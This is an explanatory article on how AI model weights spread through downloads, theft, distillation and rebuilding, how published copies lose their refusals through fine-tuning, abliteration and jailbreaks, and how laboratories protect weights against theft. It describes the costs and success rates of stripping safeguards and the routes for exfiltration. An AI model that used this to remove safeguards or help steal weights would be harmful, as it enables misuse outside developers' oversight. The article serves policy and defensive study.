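# How people copy powerful AI models, and the case for withholding models and research

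## What a copy of an AI model consists of

An artificial intelligence (AI) model behind a chatbot or coding assistant consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program for combining them. Computing the weights takes a developer months and a great deal of money, but they can then be copied like any other computer file, and anyone who has them can run the model. People without the weights can still get close to the same result by training their own model on the original's answers or by building an equivalent from published research.

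The spread of a capability to more actors, whether they copy a model or build an equivalent, is usually called proliferation. People disagree about whether to slow it. With a copy of a model's weights, a university can examine the model and a small firm can run it without depending on a supplier, but a criminal group or a hostile state can also use it out of the developer's sight. Some developers publish their weights to allow the first kind of use, others withhold them to prevent the second, and some researchers and governments would withhold research results too. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses a narrower definition of proliferation, limited to the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leaks or theft, and includes misuse in it. The wider definition also covers rivals who build an equivalent without the original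 file, and it leaves open whether the spread does harm. Whether AI systems could copy themselves without a person directing it is a separate question.

### Training a model and running it

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are sequences of tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word, and the model is first trained to predict the next token.

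The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training processes an enormous body of material over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training adapts the base model for use, with less computation and more human labour. It includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Running the model, or "inference", means passing a user's text through the weights to get one token, adding that token to the text, and repeating.

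Training a model takes far more computation than producing an answer with it. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes this approximation as standard practice. Producing one token takes about 2 × N operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Training takes three times as many operations per token because the algorithm also has to work out how each weight should change. An answer of T tokens takes about 2 × N × T operations. Dividing the training total by this figure cancels N, so training takes about as much computation as producing 3 × D / T answers.

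The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) documents a Japanese model with 8 billion weights and about 10.5 trillion training tokens. Its pre-training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, so pre-training used as much computation as some 31 billion answers. This excludes the computation for reading the user's prompt. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can use far more tokens on a hard problem, but even at 100,000 tokens per answer, pre-training used as much computation as more than 300 million answers.

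Running a model can be expensive in total even when each answer is cheap. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computation for training and research and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Someone who copies a finished model avoids the training and research costs and can choose how much to spend on running it.

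### What there is to copy

The weights are the most valuable single item. Developers commonly store each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the file smaller but the weights less precise. At 8 bits (1 byte) per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer it in about 2.2 hours. At 4 bits per weight, the file size and transfer time both halve.

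Real models are in this range. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. That comes to at least 1.4 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to transfer on the same line.

Other things are worth copying besides the weights:

- The training code turns data into weights. It is less portable than it looks: Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that code which depends on an organisation's private libraries is largely unrunnable elsewhere.
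- The training data may be no harder to move than the weights. The Pile, a widely used text collection, takes up 1,346 gigabytes by the same paper's account.
- Methods are the design of the network and the recipe for training it. Developers often publish them in part, and the LLM-jp project put its complete training configurations online.
- Unwritten know-how covers what a team learned and never wrote down, such as which ideas failed at scale. It travels mostly when people change jobs or talk.
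- Behaviour is what any customer of a service sees. A customer who collects enough answers has training material for another model.

A copy of a model's weights contains only the weights and the behaviour they produce. It leaves out what the developer built around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, the finished product that may add web access, a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's machines, so they don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are copied with them, though whoever holds the copy can often remove them by further training.

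### What the copier saves, and what running the copy costs

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive single training run to date. These estimates are substantially uncertain, but they rise roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. Companies spend even more in total. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

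Much lower figures also circulate, but they usually include fewer of the costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports $5.576 million for the base model under R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement-learning stage. The first figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, which usually account for most of the spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models accounted for only about a tenth of that. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

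So a competitor who already knows what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. If that happens in practice, companies behind the frontier would be expected to put a larger share of their research computation into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive. Someone who obtains the weights avoids all the costs of development, including staff. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of development costs to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy.

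Someone who copies a model also needs hardware to run it. The chips must hold all the model's weights in memory, so a large model needs several chips. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues priced the chips needed for two open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed eight Nvidia H100 chips at 8 bits per weight, which cost at least $200,000 before the cost of servers. At 16 bits, with the longest prompts the model accepts, it needed twelve, or about $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200 chips, or about $256,000. Renting chips avoids the upfront cost. A model with 8 billion weights is small enough to run on a personal computer.

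According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Korean model A.X K2 planned its pre-training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. The model has 688 billion weights, which take up 688 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight of the same chips have more than enough memory to hold them.

Serving many people takes more chips, but far fewer per person. To produce each token, the chips must read the weights from memory, which is the bottleneck. One pass can serve a whole batch of users, so a single user occupies nearly as much hardware as a few hundred. For a trillion-weight model at 4 bits on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculated that total output rises with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870, after which each extra user only slows the others. After calibration against real tests, the calculation put the rack's output at roughly 400,000 tokens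 per second. The same gap between one user and many exists for Kimi K3. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold it, but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 64 or more chips as the recommended scale for deployment.

This economy of scale weakens the incentive to run a private copy. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so a thousand-token answer costs 1.5 cents, too little to justify buying a server for ordinary needs. The remaining reasons to run a private copy are privacy, control over the model, and freedom from the developer's rules. Waiting also lowers the cost of a given level of ability. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

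### Open-weight models, closed models and the four routes

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through a service the developer runs. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading when the training data and code stay private. CFG gives the example of Llama 3, for which Meta published the weights but neither the training data nor all of the code. Solaiman and colleagues also distinguish between available and accessible models. A model that needs $250,000 worth of chips is available to everyone but accessible only to the few who can afford them.

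Open-weight models can now compete with leading closed ones. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, ranked its open-weight model behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the others the company tested. Moonshot AI chose to publish the model's weights. When a developer withholds them, someone who wants a copy has three other ways to get one.

| Route | What the copier needs | What the copier ends up with |
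| --- | --- | --- |
| Download of published weights | An internet connection, storage, and chips to run the model | An exact copy, free to modify |
| Theft of unpublished weights | A way into the developer's systems or help from an insider, then storage and chips | An exact copy of a model the developer meant to keep, without its later updates |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Access to the original's answers in bulk, a model to train, and some training hardware | A different model with some of the original's abilities |
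| Rebuilding from research | Published methods, data, skilled staff, many chips and a large budget | A new model of similar ability, and the skill to make the next one |

The first two routes give the copier the model file, so the copy can do everything the original can from the first day. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, and how much of the teacher's ability it gains depends on the questions the teacher is asked and on how capable the student already was. Rebuilding is the most expensive route and the only one that a developer cannot block by guarding its own computers.

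A company may combine these routes by starting from downloaded weights, fine-tuning them on a rival's answers and borrowing methods from papers. Denain and Wu list publications, rumours, training on a frontier model's outputs and study of its behaviour among the ways that followers catch up, and add that just knowing something is possible helps a competitor decide where to look. Such help matters to companies with little computing power of their own. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in early 2026.

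### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that runs a closed model can still ban a user, add a filter, or switch the model off after release, because every request passes through its own machines. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working model, which they can run without contacting the developer, store offline, or pass on. The developer can delete its own page and ask other sites to do the same, but it has no list of who holds copies. A licence restrains only people who expect someone to enforce it. CFG concludes that a model that gets out will probably stay available forever.

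The method for making a model can also remain public after the model is withdrawn. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca for under $600 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model. They took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it remained on GitHub.

Many users want their own copy because it is permanent. A hospital or laboratory that hosts its own copy keeps sensitive data in-house and knows that the version it tested will still be there next year. Solaiman and colleagues count privacy and stable access among the main benefits of local hosting, and list as a drawback that the developer cannot monitor what happens on someone else's hardware.

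Physical weapons are harder to spread than model weights. A state that hands over a missile has one fewer, and a recipient who wants a second must find or build it. Every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, which is scarce, hard to make and possible for inspectors to weigh. The thousandth copy of a model's weights costs as little as the first, and the owner of the original loses nothing and may not notice the copying. CFG compares weights to the digital plans for 3D-printed firearms, which are a closer match because nobody can recall them either. But each gun still needs material and assembly, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can use a weights file as it is. Published weights also never wear out, though newer models overtake them.

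The hardware needed to train and run a model is still physical. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase it takes from Sastry and colleagues. These are roughly the properties inspectors need in uranium, and a file lacks them. A government that controls chips can therefore limit how many people train large models or run them at scale, even after the weights are public. It has much less control over one person with one rented server, and Kembery expects even that control to weaken as smaller models, which need fewer chips, become more capable.

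## How published weights spread and lose their safeguards

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its language model GLM-5.2. Within weeks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, was running its own copy. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai's service. Anyone with enough hardware could have done the same, then altered the model and passed it on.

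### From one release to many copies

Once a developer posts a model's weights on a hosting site, users can upload the same files to other sites, called mirrors, so a copy stays online if the original page disappears. They can also publish compressed versions, which use fewer bits per weight. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. To check that compression had not damaged the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Compression may harm a model's safety more than its ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the changes that can impair safety.

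Other users make new models from the published weights. Some fine-tune the original model for a particular job, and some merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. They can upload the result under a new name, and someone else can then modify it further. After several rounds in several countries, it is hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour or who should answer for it.

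Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through cloud companies that run the models on their own chips and sell the answers, often without any contract with the developer. Some licences explicitly allow this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion weights, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material. The buyer gets whatever safeguards the cloud company chooses to add. CAISI cautions that tests run through such services could give different results from its own, especially on safety.

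OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. They also count thousands of text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may download the same file twenty times and a company may serve millions of customers from a single download.

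Researchers have some tools for tracing copies. A watermark is a signal that the developer hides in a model to identify it later. Users can disable a watermark that depends on the program that generates the text, so more durable watermarks are built into the weights. Other methods compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other, and researchers have used them to reconstruct family trees of models. But the comparison requires both models' weights, which outsiders rarely have when a company sells a descendant as a closed product.

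### Chinese weights in American products

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) collected documents from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and met with agencies, companies and researchers. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes the first part of the report. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

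Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use the models. The committees acknowledged this, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and accepted that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

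People can easily lose track of where a model came from. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. The chairs argue more convincingly that a model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower, because users can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

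A descendant can also inherit behaviour that its new owner never tested. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Commercial terms can change too. Newer licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, which affects companies that want the next version, but they can keep running the copy they already have.

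The report's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, interviewed in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), valued the report for explaining the risk of leaving the low-cost market to China. In August, Chinese industry experts had already dismissed the inquiry as politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

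The chairs object to Chinese control of the models, not to the publication of weights, and they want an American open-weight programme to compete with the Chinese one. That would address the worry about dependence on Beijing, but American weights would lose their safeguards in the same way as Chinese ones.

### Why the safeguards come off

People who host a model themselves escape the developer's filters and monitoring. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the host can choose not to run it. One Chinese military project described in the House report called for models from four developers to run on a network disconnected from the internet. Nobody outside such a network can see what its users ask or block their access.

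Copies of a model's weights retain its refusals, but these are fragile because of how models learn them. A model acquires most of its knowledge before post-training teaches it to decline certain requests. Post-training mostly changes how the model responds, so the knowledge remains in the weights. Someone who fine-tunes the model on examples of compliance can reverse the refusal training with the same kind of algorithm that produced it. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals by accident. Another technique, called abliteration, edits the weights directly to remove refusals and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact.

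Removing a model's refusals takes some skill and money, but other people can use the altered copy without that skill. If the work costs $4,400 and a thousand people use the copy, that is $4.40 per user, and uploaders commonly charge nothing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reported that modified versions of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, were online within days of its release. Hosting sites ban some harmful models but struggle to find them all among so many uploads. GLM-5.3 is far too large to run on a laptop, but users can rent suitable servers by the hour.

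Closed models have weak safeguards too, but their developers can fix a weakness for every user once they know of it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can fix only the next version. In the first half of 2026, the best-known attacks were still jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

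### Tests on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with its weights unaltered. The model refused most of 30 requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it 10 longer tasks that required a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, but stated no bad intent. The model never refused in up to 300 turns. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

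SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a starker result, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two evaluations probably conflict less than they seem to. GLM-5.2 had been trained to recognise openly malicious requests, so it was less likely to recognise a harmful task without such wording. Attackers have no reason to state a malicious purpose, so tasks that don't state one are the better guide to real misuse.

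CAISI described its figures as a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because it tested only prompts and did not remove any safeguards from the weights. Anthropic went further with GLM-5.3 by testing a version with altered weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that three simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, with the 100% figure coming from the altered version. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of that difference comes from access rather than better training, because, by Vonk's account, two of the three techniques require a degree of control that Anthropic does not give its customers.

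Altering the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400. It estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The altered model refused only 2–12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The House report gives the same $4,400 cost but a slightly different drop in refusals, from about 95% to 3–6%.

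Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai said it had withheld the weights for two weeks after the model's August launch to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Both accounts can be true if the hardening added refusals that others could remove. Fasano and colleagues also note that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

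Altered models from other developers behave similarly. In a pilot test of how terrorists might misuse chatbots, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated open-weight models. The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence on hacking is weaker. In autumn 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use such models, but not how much the model added to the attacker's existing abilities.

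### Training a model to resist tampering

Training a model to refuse requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so one response is to remove that knowledge. Unlearning methods train a finished model to perform badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Some developers also simulate an attacker during training. They repeatedly fine-tune the model for harm and adjust it so that this fine-tuning works less well. Others have tried to teach models false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that a model with no refusals would give wrong instructions. These beliefs often fail to carry over to differently worded questions, and they can disrupt related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

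Unlearning has proved easy to reverse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid it. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps, and standard methods fail within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The more resistant defences also tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

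In a 2025 experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and trained models on what was left. The filter worked in several stages, applying the more compute-intensive checks only to suspicious documents, and it used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. The protection lasted for thousands of steps, compared with several hundred for post-training defences.

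The difference may arise because unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning makes it accessible again. A filtered model never learned it, so an attacker has to find the material and teach the subject from the beginning. The size of filtering's advantage is less certain than its direction, because the lower figure for post-training methods comes from attacks by outsiders, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. O'Brien is also the second author of the survey that compares them. But the wider field has reached a similar view. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

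However carefully developers filter the training data, a model can still learn from what is in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a textbook passage or scientific paper containing the missing information, the model could use it to answer questions on biological threats. A model with a search tool could find such a document itself. Some unlearning methods reduced the ability to use information in the prompt, but fine-tuning undid them. A model that knows nothing of a subject may search its literature poorly, as human novices do compared with experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

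Whether filtering works also depends on the subject and on how well the developer does it. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, and it proved ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and poorly for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as offensive language. Filters also discard harmless documents, and the one in the 2025 experiment discarded many. In computer security, harmful and useful knowledge overlap so much that filtering may not be practical. A model that has never read about software flaws would be a poor tool for repairing them, and programming skill is one of the main things customers pay for. The 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 raised the most concern about computer security.

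### Problems still open in 2026

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. The most basic is whether resistance to tampering can ever be strong enough to matter. With enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make this harder. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, the attacker's main obstacle would be getting suitable training data, and nobody has established how hard that is.

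Researchers also do not yet know how well filtering will work on larger models. A more capable model may learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or piece it together from harmless ones. Filters must work in many languages, and on images as well as text. Mistakes are expensive because a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

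Testing is another weak point. Most studies test only fine-tuning attacks, but merging, compression and direct edits to the weights can also damage safeguards, and a defence that survives one kind of attack may fail against another. Developers of frontier open-weight models have seldom reported how their models behave after deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had run fine-tuning tests of this kind before release. There is no affordable way to test all of the thousands of descendants already online.

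Some proposals would let developers release a model while keeping some control over it. A developer could tie the model to approved hardware, or publish the weights in encrypted form so that users still need the developer to prepare each request. Tying a model to hardware requires special equipment and may suit only niche uses. Running a model with encrypted weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the largest open-weight models have tens of thousands of times more. In either case, users could not run the whole model independently, so it would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense.

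Because prevention is unreliable once weights are public, the Singapore Consensus also recommends measures that do not depend on the model. It calls for faster repair of software flaws, including those in critical infrastructure, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with dangerous instructions would still have trouble obtaining the materials.

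## Leaks and theft of unpublished weights

A developer that never publishes a model's weights can still lose control of them. Between October 2022 and January 2024, three models that their owners had kept private or shared only with chosen users appeared on public download sites.

### Three leaks, 2022–2024

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. In October 2022, days after it launched an anime image generator, an intruder stole source code and the image model's weights from the company's code repositories. The company had not shared the weights with anyone. The files soon circulated over BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central copy to delete. NovelAI announced the breach, and its owner, Anlatan, asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down pages that linked to the files. In one notice, the company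 wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code for the second time. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights into their own models, and many later anime image models descend from them.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers it approved case by case. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. One user proposed adding the BitTorrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta sent takedown notices but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both open and closed release, because the model was still fairly closed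 to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

In June 2023 the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) told Meta's chief executive in a letter that the company should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers had received it, what Meta had done to stop them passing it on, and whether the company had considered letting them use it through a service instead. They acknowledged that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they hold, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could stifle competition. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

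The third leak began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral and that it came close to GPT-4 on some tests. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. Mensch commented on the upload page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal.

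Only NovelAI lost its files to a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given outsiders copies of their weights, so a single careless recipient could expose them.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

A few months after the Miqu leak, the research organisation RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, now the common reference for how well a developer protects its models. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and found real-world examples of most.

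RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes a system that could probably stop the corresponding class, although RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this for SL5.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures added at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
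| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tracking of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access | Central storage; software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy; an insider-threat programme |
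| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely disconnected network; supervised access for everyone |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps. SL3 is the first level designed to stop a company's own employees, and RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a company that has only reached SL2. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a thief could take a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server, however well the main copy is guarded.

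States have advantages over criminals besides a larger budget. A leading state already has a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. It can also intercept communications, plant a recruit in the company and protect its own hackers from prosecution. Finding or buying a zero-day may cost $500,000, but a state that has already paid can use it again for very little, so estimates of an attack's cost understate what states can do. RAND identified eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, and a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

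For this reason, a developer at SL4 no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections. It stores the weights on isolated machines and enforces the rules with specialised hardware, which an intruder who controls the software cannot simply reconfigure. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for routine use. The number of independent security layers also doubles at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

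In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable for a model connected to the internet, and thought some of the measures it requires might take about five years to develop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some believed SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because most state operations go undiscovered for years and, according to many of the national security experts, the vast majority never become public.

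The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is to let more people work with the model through narrow interfaces that return answers and measurements but never the file, which Meta's researchers and Mistral's customer had.

### Limits on outgoing data

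An engineer can memorise a new training method, but a model's weights are too large to memorise and have to be copied. Developers can exploit this by capping the amount of data that leaves the machines holding the weights. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to extract 1 terabyte, and at least 140 days to extract Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes. Without a cap, either transfer could take an afternoon or less.

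Outgoing data is hard to cap for a model in commercial use because the model has to send out answers. Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 chips running a trillion-weight model would produce roughly 400,000 tokens per second. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 138 gigabytes a day. A daily cap of 10 gigabytes would block most of the rack's output, but a cap loose enough for all its answers would also let the 500-gigabyte model out in under four days. A thief who used the whole allowance would cut off every customer and be noticed, while one who used only 1% of it to avoid detection would need about a year.

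This arithmetic may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and severely disruptive. Both groups can be right about different machines. A storage system or a research cluster has little reason to send much data out, so a tight cap disrupts little there. Machines that serve millions of customers need a looser cap, so the developer has to rely more on checking the data that leaves.

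Even a tight cap on outbound data only delays a theft, which helps if someone is watching the traffic and can stop the transfer before it finishes. The cap has to cover every machine that holds a copy of the weights, and it can't stop a person from walking out with a storage device. A thief who will settle for a compressed model, like the one that Mistral's customer leaked, also has less data to move.

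A slow theft also loses the thief most of the model's lead over open-weight models. Those models are about four months behind, so someone who spends 100 days extracting a newly released closed model would have only about three weeks of that lead left.

### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories don't publish detailed accounts of their defences, so outsiders have to estimate. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the nonprofit Far.ai, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4. The speaker stressed that no laboratory states this publicly. If the guess is right, a typical frontier laboratory can resist opportunistic hackers, is still building defences against organised criminals and insiders, and could not reliably stop a state.

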